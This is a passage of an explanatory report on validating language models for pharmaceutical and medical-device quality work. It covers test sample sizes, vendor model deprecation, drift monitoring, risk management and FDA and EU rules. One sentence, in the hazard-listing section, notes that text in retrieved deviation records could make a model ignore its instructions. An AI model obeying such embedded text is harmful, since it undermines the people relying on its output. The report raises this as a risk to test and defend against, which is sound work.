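A company also has to decide what failure rate to aim for. Under the draft Annex 22, a system must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, but Drapeau says most organisations have never measured that process's performance. Zhao and colleagues had a baseline for self-driving cars because American road statistics put the rate for human drivers at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

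The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the baseline. If human inspectors miss 8 percent of cracked vials, testers can be 95 percent confident that a machine misses fewer if it finds all of 36 independently chosen cracked vials. If the inspectors miss one in a thousand, the machine has to find all of 2,995. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued in 1993 that because surgeons are known to make mistakes, even a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce the risk to patients.

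Until a company measures the error rate of its present process, it cannot tell whether a target of one error in a thousand is stricter or more lenient. If staff misclassify about 8 percent of deviation reports, the company needs roughly 700 reports with a reliable second classification to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. For root causes, it would first need a way to establish the right answer, because the original investigator's conclusion may be wrong.

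## Whether test evidence stays valid when the model changes

A company that has tested a model on 2,995 reports without a failure has evidence about that model only. It can rely on the evidence next month only if the system is the same, or if it knows what has changed and why the change is harmless. For the tablet release program, an engineer could read the code and work out what a new lower limit would affect. Nobody can do this for a retrained language model, because training can alter any of its billions of parameters. An update meant to improve the model's arithmetic may also change how it classifies deviation reports, so the company has no sound basis for deciding which old tests it can skip.

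### What can change in a hosted model

A model on a vendor's servers is one part of a larger system. The vendor may add standing instructions to every prompt (a system prompt) and screen inputs and outputs with safety filters. Drapeau points out that any of these can change, as can the model's parameters (weights) and the software and chips that run it. Many applications also look up documents in the customer's own archive and add them to the prompt.

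| Part of the system | Can the customer see a change? |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Yes, if the customer requests a fixed version |
| Vendor's system prompt and safety filters | Usually only if the vendor announces it |
| Serving software and chips | Rarely, except through changes in the output |
| Settings the service accepts | Yes, if requests start to fail; no, if the service ignores the setting |
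| Customer's own prompt and documents | Yes, if the customer keeps records of versions |

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each Claude model identifier refers to one fixed set of parameters. This guarantee does not cover the request router, safety filters or sampling software, and updates to these occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior". Anthropic doesn't quantify "minor", and small changes can matter. In the experiment by Xin and colleagues, server load alone altered some of Qwen's final answers.

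Changes to settings are easier to notice than changes to safety filters, which might go unnoticed for months. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed the temperature setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include it now return an error. A company that had approved a Claude model at temperature zero could not carry that setting over to the new interface, but it would find out at once.

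In 2026, one customer complained on the OpenAI Developer Community forum that non-English voice agents had got worse between two versions of a speech model, and another complained that a model had changed although the customer's configuration had not. These complaints don't show how common or how large such changes are. A company can find out how a change affects its own task only by testing both versions.

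### How long a fixed version lasts

Customers can avoid unannounced changes to the parameters by requesting a specific version, which engineers call pinning. They have to check that the name they request isn't an alias, which the vendor can point at a different model. In 2026, Google Cloud described aliases that switch automatically to the newest stable Gemini model. Anthropic's "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias for the latest dated version, but "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has the same format, is a fixed version.

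Providers eventually withdraw pinned versions too. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to act sooner. It may give as little as two weeks' notice for preview models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. The last column of the table shows how many new deviation reports a site that writes 10,000 a year would collect during the notice period.

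| Model | Date of version | Notice given | Shutdown | New reports during notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 5,000 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 2,500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 1,700 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 Nov 2025 | 23 Nov 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 | 1,600 |

These versions last between 14 and 21 months. Only GPT-5's notice period is long enough to collect 2,995 new reports, the number needed to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand. With 1,600 reports and no failures, the site could only rule out a failure rate of about one in 530. The site can start earlier if the replacement is already available, or use older reports and accept the risk that they were in the new model's training data.

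OpenAI gave three months' notice of GPT-4.1's retirement instead of six, with no reason in its list of retirements. The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by November OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that had begun testing GPT-5.6 Sol in August could continue with it, but might then have to change models again sooner than if it switched to GPT-6.1 Sol.

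Other companies that host the same models set their own retirement dates. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* scheduled the retirement of Claude Opus 4 for 1 May, about six weeks before Anthropic retired it from its own service. DigitalOcean notifies customers 14 days before it retires a model, though it may adjust this period for models from vendors such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

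### Keeping the old version or testing the new one

The surest way for a company to keep a model version is to download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters, and run it on its own machines, where no vendor can withdraw or alter it. Renting the same model from a host does not provide this protection. Snowflake, for example, scheduled two of OpenAI's open-weight models for removal on the same day as Claude Opus 4. A customer could move an identical copy elsewhere, but would have to test the new installation because different software or chips can change the model's answers.

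When a company takes over running the model from its vendor, it becomes responsible for everything the vendor used to do. It has to qualify the servers, install security updates and replace worn-out hardware, and each of these jobs can change the installation. But the company decides when to make each change and can keep the old installation running until the new one passes its tests.

Companies that need a hosted model can ask for a supplier agreement that keeps a version available for a fixed term, requires warning of changes to filters and serving software, and lets them run the old and new versions side by side. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. Drapeau says that no such agreement reduces the quality unit's responsibility for what it approves. An agreement also helps only if the vendor tells the customer about changes, and a small manufacturer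 may lack the bargaining power to demand this.

When a new version of the model arrives, the company reruns a fixed set of test cases, which is called regression testing. Overall accuracy is a poor summary of the result. Suppose both versions classify 3,000 reports, and the new one corrects 18 of the old version's mistakes but makes 12 new ones. It has six fewer errors in total, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the 12 new errors include high-risk reports rated low, the company may still have to reject the new version. The acceptance criteria therefore need separate limits for the most serious errors.

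The company can also run both versions on current reports, as OpenAI recommends before a switch. Experts then read only the reports on which the versions disagree, perhaps 30 in 3,000. This means much less reading for the experts, but it does not catch mistakes that both versions make. The company also has to finish the comparison before the old version shuts down.

Companies should also keep their own copies of the tests. OpenAI made its hosted testing platform, Evals, read-only at the end of October 2026 and scheduled it to close a month later. Any customer that kept its regression tests there had to move them.

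### Changes the FDA approves in advance

Medical device manufacturers in the United States normally need the FDA's authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that intends to retrain a model every few months might therefore have to apply repeatedly. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

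The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three documents, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current version, keeps them:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new images of the same type. The changes must stay within the device's intended use.
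- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage its data, retrain the model, evaluate the performance of the result and release the update. It sets the acceptance criteria in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

Under the 2024 text, the manufacturer compares each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. If each version were compared only with the last, and its detection rate for cracked vials could be one percentage point lower, five updates could take a machine from 95 to 90 percent without failing a test.

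If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the result and leave the change out. It may repeat the tests if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. Departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", legal terms for products that companies may not sell. The FDA will also consider plans in which software installs updates automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on what such updates can change.

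These plans suit a manufacturer that trains its own model. A manufacturer that builds a device on a vendor's language model would struggle to write the protocol, because it doesn't know how the vendor will retrain the model or on what data. It could try to describe the change as replacing a named model with its successor, subject to a fixed set of tests. It's uncertain whether the FDA would find that specific enough, since the successor may not exist when the agency reviews the plan. The plans are a better fit for changes to the serving system, and the FDA's examples of possible modifications include updated cloud infrastructure.

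A plan also works only if the manufacturer can keep the old version when the new one fails. With a hosted model, the vendor may shut down the old version anyway, leaving the manufacturer with no approved model. A plan for a hosted model needs a fallback, such as a second approved model or a return to manual work. Medicines factories could write a similar plan into their own change control, but they would need the same kind of fallback.

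### Monitoring inputs, outputs and fixed test cases

The work a system does may change even if the system itself does not. Input drift is a change in the material the model receives, such as reports from a new site or in another language. Performance drift is a change in how well the model does its task, and it can occur without input drift. For example, if a factory revises its procedure so that a certain fault now counts as high risk, an unchanged model that still rates the fault as medium is now wrong, even though the reports look the same as before.

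In a January 2025 draft, the FDA also proposed monitoring for AI-enabled devices. According to the summary in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026), manufacturers would describe how they will detect drift, track performance in patient subgroups and decide when to take corrective action. The draft sets no numerical thresholds, so each manufacturer would have to justify its own.

Companies can detect many kinds of input drift quickly because they do not need to know the right answers. Software can count reports by site, language, length or type of equipment and raise an alarm when the mix changes. It can also track the model's outputs. If the share of reports that the model rated high risk fell from 5 to 2 percent, comparing about 585 reports from before the fall with 585 from after it would probably detect the change. The site with 10,000 reports a year would collect the second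 group in about three weeks. Staff would still have to find out whether the factory had become safer or the model had become worse.

In Bhandari's packaging site case, this kind of monitoring could have alerted staff sooner. If one report in twenty is normally high risk, the chance of 59 reports in a row without a high rating is less than 5 percent. An alarm would have given staff a reason to check the model, though it would not have proved the model wrong, since packaging may produce fewer serious events than sterile manufacturing.

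To detect hidden changes by a vendor, a company can send the model the same 100 reports every night. If the 100 are a random sample and an update changes the classification of 2 percent of all reports, the test has an 87 percent chance of including at least one that changes. If the update affects only one report in a thousand, the chance is about 10 percent, so the nightly test will probably miss a change that rare.

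The test works best on an installation with repeatable outputs, where any difference means something has changed. On a hosted service, the company first has to measure the normal variation. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated prompts at temperature zero and found the equivalent of about seven different answers in 30 runs from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, and about three from a small Llama model running locally. These figures are only a rough guide, partly because the gpt-4o-mini version she names does not appear in OpenAI's retirement lists. She also counted any difference in wording as a different answer, so a test that compares only risk classes should give fewer false alarms.

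### How long it takes to notice more failures

Performance drift is much harder to detect when failures are rare. Suppose a model's failure rate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. To find out, the company checks $n$ outputs from before the change and $n$ from after it, and compares the number of failures. If it accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real doubling (80 percent power, in statistical language), it needs approximately

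$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the old and new failure rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen chances of a false alarm and of detection. For this doubling, $n$ is about 23,500. The company would expect some 24 failures in the first period and 47 in the second. With much smaller samples, random variation could easily hide a doubling or produce an apparent one.

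| Change in failure rate | Checked outputs in each period | Time per period, checking every report | Time per period, checking 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 2 years 4 months | 47 years |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 12 weeks | 4 years 7 months |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1,050 | 5 to 6 weeks | 2 years 1 month |
| 0.1% to 5% | 160 | 6 days | 4 months |

The times are for the site with 10,000 reports a year. Even if the company already knew the old rate exactly, it would need about 10,000 outputs from after the change to detect the doubling, and collecting them would take about a year. By then the vendor might well have announced the model's retirement.

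All these figures assume that the checkers are always right. If they overlook half of the failures, the observed rate rises only from 0.05 to 0.1 percent, and the company needs about 47,000 outputs in each period. If they instead find every failure but also wrongly flag 1 percent of correct outputs, the company needs about 180,000, because the false alarms outnumber the real failures. For root-cause explanations, checkers may have no reliable answer to compare the output with.

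Incident reports can reveal some failures without this much counting. If a reviewer finds an invented laboratory result, the company can investigate the same day, and one case may be enough to stop using the model. But incident reports only cover errors that someone notices. If a new kind of error affects one output in a thousand and staff notice three in ten of these errors, the first report will come after about 3,300 outputs on average, or four months at the example site. A low number of reports may mean either that the model is working well or that reviewers have stopped looking carefully.

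Pooling results from many sites would speed up detection. Fifty sites of this size that used the same version and checked every output would collect 23,500 results in about 17 days. A vendor could organise this if its customers agreed to share their results. Each site would still have to compare its own results separately, because a fault that affects only a packaging plant might not show in the average of all fifty.

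## Risk management as the proposed replacement, step by step

A company may need years to notice that a rare failure has become twice as common, so it cannot be very confident that last year's validation still applies. Supporters of risk management would therefore have the company ask whether the risk of each use is acceptable and stays so, instead of whether the model is validated. The same model can give a wrong answer in a brainstorming session and in a batch decision, but only the error in the batch decision can affect a patient, so a single judgment of the model is of little use.

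In October 2025, ISPE asked the European regulators to allow generative models, and even models that learn in use, in critical GMP applications if the company has rigorously evaluated them and justified the use through risk management. The amount of human review would depend on how critical the process is and how much testing the model has had. Automated monitoring could pick out the outputs that an expert needs to see.

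The procedure ISPE has in mind is well established. Medicines manufacturers follow ICH's guideline Q9, which Europe adopted in its current form as the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023). Medical device manufacturers follow the international standard ISO 14971. Under both, the risk management cycle continues for as long as the product or process exists.

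In this example, a language model reads the record of a manufacturing deviation, writes a half-page summary and proposes a severity class of minor, major or critical. A quality reviewer reads the summary and confirms or changes the class. A deviation classed as minor does not delay the release of the batch. As before, the site writes 10,000 deviation reports a year.

### From hazards to an estimate of harm

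Under Q9, the team asks what might go wrong, how likely it is and how serious the consequences would be. This work should be more formal when the matter is more uncertain, important or complex, and a shortage of resources does not justify doing less. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Harm includes damage to health from a medicine shortage, so the team also has to consider errors of excessive caution that could cause one.

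| Error in the output | What could follow | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Summary omits a failed filter test and proposes "minor" | The company releases a batch that may not be sterile | Infection |
| Summary contains a test result that is not in the record | The reviewer accepts a false explanation and the fault recurs | Depends on the fault |
| Summary names the wrong batch | A sound batch stays on hold and a faulty one goes out | Depends on the fault |
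| Summary proposes "critical" for a trivial event | A sound batch stays on hold during a needless investigation | Shortage |

Lists of known problems can help the team find less obvious hazards. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, sorts the risks of language models into six categories. One is unequal quality between groups, which for this tool could mean better summaries for large sites than for small ones. Another is instability after a change to the model, the prompt or the documents it draws on. Zhou also warns that text in a retrieved document can cause a model to ignore its instructions. A deviation record may well contain pasted emails, which could include such text.

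ISO 14971 has the manufacturer trace the sequence of events that leads from a hazard to a harm. In the first row of the table, the model must leave out the failed test, the reviewer must miss the omission, and the batch must be contaminated and reach a patient. If $N$ is the number of uses a year, $e$ the share of outputs that are seriously wrong, $m$ the share of those that the reviewer misses and $h$ the share of missed errors that cause harm, the expected number of harms a year is

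$$N \times e \times m \times h$$

The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Reviewer misses 5% | Reviewer misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Seriously wrong (2%) | 200 | 200 |
| Missed by the reviewer | 10 | 80 |
| Harms (10% of those missed) | 1 | 8 |

Both columns use the same model. To make up for the less attentive reviewer by improving the model alone, the company would have to cut the model's rate of serious errors from 2 to 0.25 percent.

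Multiplying the shares works only if each share describes the cases that reach that stage. Suppose experts examine all 200 wrong summaries and judge that 20 of them, or 10 percent, would cause harm if nobody corrected them. The reviewer misses ten of the 200. If those ten are a random selection, one of them will cause harm on average. But the dangerous errors may be mostly omissions, which are hard to spot in a summary, and then all ten missed errors could be dangerous. If the reviewer misses only harmless errors, none will cause harm. The same shares are therefore compatible with anything from zero to ten harms a year.

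Many companies use scores instead of probabilities, as Q9 allows. In failure mode and effects analysis, a common method, the team typically scores severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three. An error scored 9, 2 and 5 gets 90, the same as one scored 3, 6 and 5, although the first might kill a patient and the second might only delay paperwork. The European Medicines Agency's text warns that badly designed scales make assessments subjective, and that different people will assign different probabilities to the same harm.

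The team then compares the estimate with its criteria for acceptable risk. Q9 sets no numerical limit, and the acceptable level depends on the case. For example, a team might tolerate one late delivery a year, but not one bloodstream infection.

The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, recommends comparing the risk with the state of the art, which for reading and judging documents usually means human performance. By that standard, a model that overlooks a customer complaint may be acceptable, because people overlook complaints too, but one that invents a scientific source is not, because experts do not normally do that. An invented test result in a deviation summary would presumably be unacceptable for the same reason. A calculation of expected harm would give both kinds of error the same weight if their consequences were the same. However, reviewers may be worse at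 catching mistakes they have never seen a colleague make, so it is sensible to count these separately.

### Controls, residual risk and review

If the risk is too high, the company adds controls. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer first tries to design the hazard out, then adds protective measures, and relies on warnings and training only for what remains. For the deviation tool, the company could design out part of the hazard by not giving the model the riskiest reports. Suppose deviations in sterile filling make up a tenth of the reports but account for 60 percent of the expected harm. If people handle those 1,000 reports without the model, the expected harm from the tool falls from 1 to 0.4 a year.

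A protective measure could be a simple program that searches the original record for phrases such as "failed" or "out of limits" and blocks the classification "minor" when it finds one. Training comes last because it works only if reviewers remember, even when they are busy, to look for what a summary leaves out.

Controls can create new risks, so Q9 advises revisiting the risk assessment after adding them. If reading a full record takes half an hour longer than reading a summary, reading full records for those 1,000 reports takes 500 hours of staff time away from other work. The blocking program may also make reviewers less careful, because they assume it has already caught the bad cases.

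Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls are applied, and someone with the necessary authority has to decide whether to accept it. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to evaluate both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk. Ten hazards that each cause 0.1 harms a year may look negligible individually, but together they cause one harm a year, as much as the tool in the example. If the manufacturer finds further controls impractical, it may weigh the residual risk against the benefits.

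Acceptance is provisional under Q9. The company reviews the decision after planned events, such as a process change, and unplanned ones, such as a recall, and it reviews riskier uses more often. Counting harms is a poor basis for this review because a site that averages one harm a year has a 37 percent chance of having none in a given year, and it may never connect an infection with a faulty summary.

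The reviewer's corrections are easier to count, but a drop in corrections is as ambiguous as a drop in incident reports. In the first column of the example, the reviewer corrects 190 serious errors a year, or about 16 a month. If that falls to ten a month, the model may have improved, or the reviewer may be missing 40 percent of the errors instead of 5 percent. Finding out which requires comparing a sample of the approved summaries with the original records.

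### Precedents for scaling the evidence to the risk

Regulators already let companies vary the evidence according to the risk. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) covers software, including AI tools, that device makers use in production and quality systems. For each function, the manufacturer considers what would happen if it failed. If a failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety, the function has a "high process risk" and generally needs more rigorous testing, often with a written script. Otherwise a lighter method may be enough, such as letting experienced testers explore the software without a script.

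In two of the FDA's examples, a program orders materials and has them delivered to the production line. The examples differ mainly in whether a person checks the materials before use. If a qualified person does, that person should reject the wrong ones, so the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate. The risk is high if the software also does the checking. The FDA gives no figure for how often the person would miss a mix-up.

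Another example, similar to the deviation tool, is the system in which a device maker records products that fail to meet their specifications. The function that opens a record and assigns it to someone does not have a high process risk, because staff separate and label the affected product by other means. The function that prompts the user to consider correcting or removing products already distributed has a high process risk, so the manufacturer tests it with a detailed script and repeats the tests in various scenarios. By the same reasoning, a model that only writes summaries for the file would need fairly little testing, and a model whose rating of "minor" allows a batch to go ahead would need much more.

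A human check is less effective for the deviation tool than in the FDA's example, where the person checking delivered materials looks at the materials themselves. A reviewer who sees only the model's summary, and not the deviation record, has no independent way of noticing what the model left out.

The FDA does not offer this approach as a substitute for validation. Device makers must still validate the software, and the guidance describes how to do so with no more effort than the risk justifies. (For medicines, the FDA has proposed a separate grid that ranks uses of AI by the model's influence and the consequences of a wrong decision.)

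The industry's own guidance also combines risk management with testing. In *New ISPE Framework Targets Uncertainty In Pharma's AI Deployment*, Stockton, Heitmann and O'Connell discuss the AI guide that ISPE published in 2025 as part of GAMP, its series on computerised systems. Stockton and Heitmann, who helped lead work on the guide, describe a risk-based approach for everything from rule-based programs to language models. One of the guide's case studies uses language models to summarise safety information about medicines, a task much like summarising deviations.

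The GAMP guide is more permissive than the draft Annex 22 because it covers systems that learn in use and may install new versions of themselves. For these systems, Stockton and colleagues call for thorough change control and criteria for stopping a system that behaves unexpectedly. Every model still goes through development, performance evaluation and formal verification before the company starts monitoring it.

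The Johner Institute goes further and argues that some uses need no validation at all. ISO 13485, the quality-management standard for device makers, contains no such exception for software in the quality system. The institute infers one from the principle that effort should match risk and from the standard's rules on validating production processes, which exempt a process if later checks fully verify its output. On this view, a company need not validate a model if someone fully checks its output, or if its errors add no risk to patients or to the company's regulatory compliance. Brainstorming product ideas qualifies, as does drafting written procedures, because people must review and approve those procedures anyway.

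The deviation tool would probably not qualify. The institute requires validation for models that evaluate customer feedback because a missed warning can endanger patients, and so can a missed deviation. It also notes that people check a tool's output less carefully once they use it routinely, and this site would use the tool about thirty times a day.

The institute considers it possible to validate language models even when their outputs vary, and rejects the idea that companies can skip validation because it cannot be done. For a model that classifies customer feedback, it suggests having several people classify a few hundred messages and having one person classify them more than once. The company then knows how much people disagree with one another and with themselves, and can require the model to do at least as well. If conventional software already does the job with fully repeatable and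 correct results, varying outputs are unacceptable.

These precedents support doing less validation for low-risk uses, but none of them lets a company use a model for a high-risk purpose without testing how well it performs.

### Risk management and testing in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes risk management a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. The July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires a continuous process throughout the system's life. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also consider foreseeable misuse and data collected after the system goes on sale. As in ISO 14971, design changes come first, then controls, then information and training, and the residual risk must be acceptable for each hazard and overall.

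The same article requires the provider to test the system before it goes on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance. The testing must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires the system to remain appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and the provider to declare its accuracy in the instructions for use.

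Together, these duties come close to the standard definition of validation, so the Act offers little support for replacing testing with risk management. It does help critics of the draft Annex 22, because it means EU law already accepts statistical thresholds as a test of consistent performance for high-risk AI, and identical outputs are not the only standard available.

Providers do not have to meet these requirements yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, which include medical devices according to the law firm Cooley. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt until their design changes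 significantly. A device maker that replaces the language model in an older product after August 2028 would have to work out whether the change is significant enough to end the exemption.

Device makers may combine the Act's risk management with the process they already run under other EU law. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on how to do this. A deviation tool in a medicines factory would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, because the Act's list of regulated products does not include medicines. The Johner Institute likewise says that language models that device makers use internally are generally not high-risk.

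### Where the probabilities come from

The main objection to the proposal is that someone has to supply the probabilities. In the deviation example, whether there is one harm a year or eight depends entirely on how many errors the reviewer misses, and a company can learn that only by testing. On this view, a company that uses risk management still faces the validation problem when it estimates the risk.

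Suppose the company takes these measurements. Experts find 20 serious errors in 1,000 summaries, reviewers miss 10 of 200 known errors, and the company follows up 50 missed errors and finds that 5 caused harm. These results match the assumed 2, 5 and 10 percent. But the samples are small, and at 95 percent confidence they are compatible with about 0.3 to 3 harms a year.

The company already needs representative records, expert graders and a fixed version of the model to get this far, and these are most of what validation would have required. The share of missed errors that cause harm is the hardest figure to obtain. At ten missed errors a year, the site would take five years to accumulate 50, and reviewers would not have noticed any of them at the time.

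Guidance on risk management supports the objection. According to Q9, the robustness of the data set "determines the quality of the output" of a risk assessment. Zhou's framework starts from risks but assigns tests to each category of risk, such as questions with known answers for factual errors and repeated test sets for instability after changes. ISPE's own proposal would allow only models that a company has rigorously evaluated.

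Defenders of the draft Annex 22 could cite the warning in Q9 that companies should not use risk management to justify a practice that regulations or guidance would otherwise make unacceptable. If the annex took effect as drafted, a manufacturer could not use a risk assessment to get around the exclusion of generative models. However, the warning has no bearing on whether regulators should adopt the exclusion.

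Testing remains necessary, as the objection says, but relying partly on a reviewer can greatly reduce the amount needed. Suppose the site will accept one harm a year and trusts the estimate that a tenth of uncorrected errors cause harm. Without a reviewer, the model's rate of serious errors would have to be below one in a thousand, and demonstrating that takes 2,995 test cases without a failure. With a reviewer who misses no more than 5 percent of errors, a rate of 2 percent is enough. By the same formula, the company can demonstrate the 2 percent with 149 summaries free of serious errors, and the 5 percent if its reviewers catch all of 59 planted errors. Only measurement can establish whether real reviewers perform that well.

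### Limiting harm without a known error rate

Supporters of risk management also reply that a company can control how often it uses a tool, how bad the worst outcome can be and how long it has to undo a mistake, even if it has no idea how often the tool is wrong.

Limiting exposure is the simplest of these. If the site uses the model for 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 similar ones, it can expect a tenth of the harm, whatever the error rate. It also helps to leave time to correct mistakes. If every batch stays in the warehouse for two weeks after its deviations are closed, staff can still correct a wrong classification before any patient is at risk. Once patients have received the medicine, a recall can only prevent further harm.

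The company can limit severity by keeping each batch on hold until a person has read the original deviation record. A wrong summary may then waste time, but it cannot release a batch by itself. Conventional software can enforce the hold, and the company can validate that software in the same way as the tablet release program. The conference abstract's proposal to validate the controls around a model is most convincing in cases like this.

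Makers of medical device software have long worked without a known failure rate. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer that cannot estimate the probability of a harm lists the possible consequences and bases its controls on those. IEC 62304, the international standard for the development of device software, is stricter. Under its 2015 amendment, the manufacturer assumes that the probability of a software failure is 1 when it assigns the software to a safety class. It then considers how severe the harm could be, and counts only controls outside the software as reducing the risk. The FDA similarly says that manufacturers should consider failures of production software that are reasonably foreseeable "as opposed to likely", so they have to plan for a power cut even if one is unlikely on any given day.

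If the company assumes that every summary is wrong and keeps the other figures the same, the example gives 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 50 harms a year. This calculation shows that the tool as first described is acceptable only if the company can demonstrate a low error rate. It is not a forecast, because staff would soon notice a tool that was always wrong. With the hold in place, the company can rule out release based on a summary alone without demonstrating a low error rate, but it still depends on people to read the original records properly.

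Even if a risk analysis assumes that the software will fail, the company still needs evidence about the software. Under IEC 62304, software that could contribute to serious injury needs more detailed design documents and more testing of its parts. A company that rents a language model from a vendor could hardly provide these, so it has a strong incentive to rely on controls outside the software. Checking the full record protects patients from a wrong summary, but the tool saves time by letting reviewers skip that record, so such controls remove much of its benefit.

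The company could keep some of the benefit by using the proposed class only to decide the order in which reviewers read the full records. Reviewers would not see the class, they would have to read every record within two working days, and every batch would stay on hold until they had finished. A critical deviation ranked last could wait the full two days, during which the line might go on making faulty product, but no record would wait longer than that, even if the model were always wrong. The company could therefore approve this use without a precise error rate. If it wants reviewers to read the summaries instead of the records, it has to measure how often the model is seriously wrong and how often reviewers notice.

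## The FDA's proposals to match evidence to use

The FDA has proposed two frameworks in which a company first defines what a model is for and then gathers as much evidence as that use requires. One covers AI that supports regulatory decisions about medicines, and the other covers medical devices built on generative AI. Neither would bar generative models from critical uses, as the draft Annex 22 would, or require identical outputs for approval. The amount and kind of testing would depend on the possible consequences of an error.

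### Seven steps for AI in decisions about medicines

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers models that produce information about whether a medicine is safe, effective or of good quality. It applies to manufacturing but not to drug discovery. A company has to establish the model's credibility, meaning justified trust in its performance for a particular context of use. The context of use specifies what the model does and what other evidence will inform the same decision.

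The table applies the FDA's seven steps to the deviation tool, which summarises each deviation record and proposes a severity class. An internal tool like this might fall outside the draft's scope, but the steps would work the same way.

| Step | For the deviation tool |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question of interest | Does this deviation need a full investigation before the batch can go out? |
| 2. Define the context of use | The model proposes a class, and a reviewer confirms or changes it |
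| 3. Assess the model risk | High, if the reviewer sees only the summary |
| 4. Plan how to establish credibility | Choose representative records, expert graders and limits for serious errors |
| 5. Carry out the plan | Run the tests |
| 6. Document the results and any departures from the plan | Report every failure, and every record that testers left out |
| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use | Approve the tool, add controls or restrict its use |

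The model risk in step 3 combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. In one of the FDA's examples, a model determines which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital in case of a life-threatening reaction. The risk is high because an error could kill someone and nothing else informs the decision. In another example, a model checks the fill level of every vial, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, so the model has less influence on the decision.

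If a company's evidence falls short at step 7, it can bring in other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model, test more rigorously, add controls, change the model or give up that use. For the deviation tool, having reviewers read the full record would reduce the model's influence, but releasing a contaminated batch would be just as serious.

The FDA adapted this approach from V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) for computer simulations of medical devices. Under V&V 40, engineers simulating the stresses in a heart valve frame, for example, use the same two factors, influence and consequence, to decide how much evidence the simulation needs. They then check that the software solves its equations correctly and compare its predictions with measurements from a few real frames. Those measurements are also evidence about untested frames,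 because the same laws of mechanics apply to them.

A language model has no such equations to check. The FDA can still use ASME's method for deciding how much evidence is enough, but the plan in step 4 has to get that evidence almost entirely from tests of the model's answers.

The trade groups PhRMA and BIO supported the risk-based approach, according to The Pharma Letter's *Drugmakers call for clarity as FDA reviews AI use in drug development*, but commenters found important parts too vague to apply. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy asked which risks companies should assess, RAPS reported, since the FDA's examples concern harm to patients rather than harm to the evidence behind a regulatory decision. For example, a faulty analysis of trial data may injure no participant but still lead the FDA to approve a drug that doesn't work. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly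 Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* still described the guidance as a draft on 24 August 2026.

### Why the FDA wants other methods for generative devices

The FDA's digital health advisory committee discussed generative devices in November 2024. The agency's briefing for that meeting, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), notes that these products may give different outputs for the same input. It also warns that the bounds of a device's intended use are hard to confirm when its model can take on new tasks.

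On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It contains 26 questions for the public and is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA leaves open whether its current legal powers would cover the paper's ideas.

According to the FDA, evaluators have traditionally tested software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" on a representative sample of both. The agency wants new methods because generative devices may have too large a range of inputs and outputs for this to be practical (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

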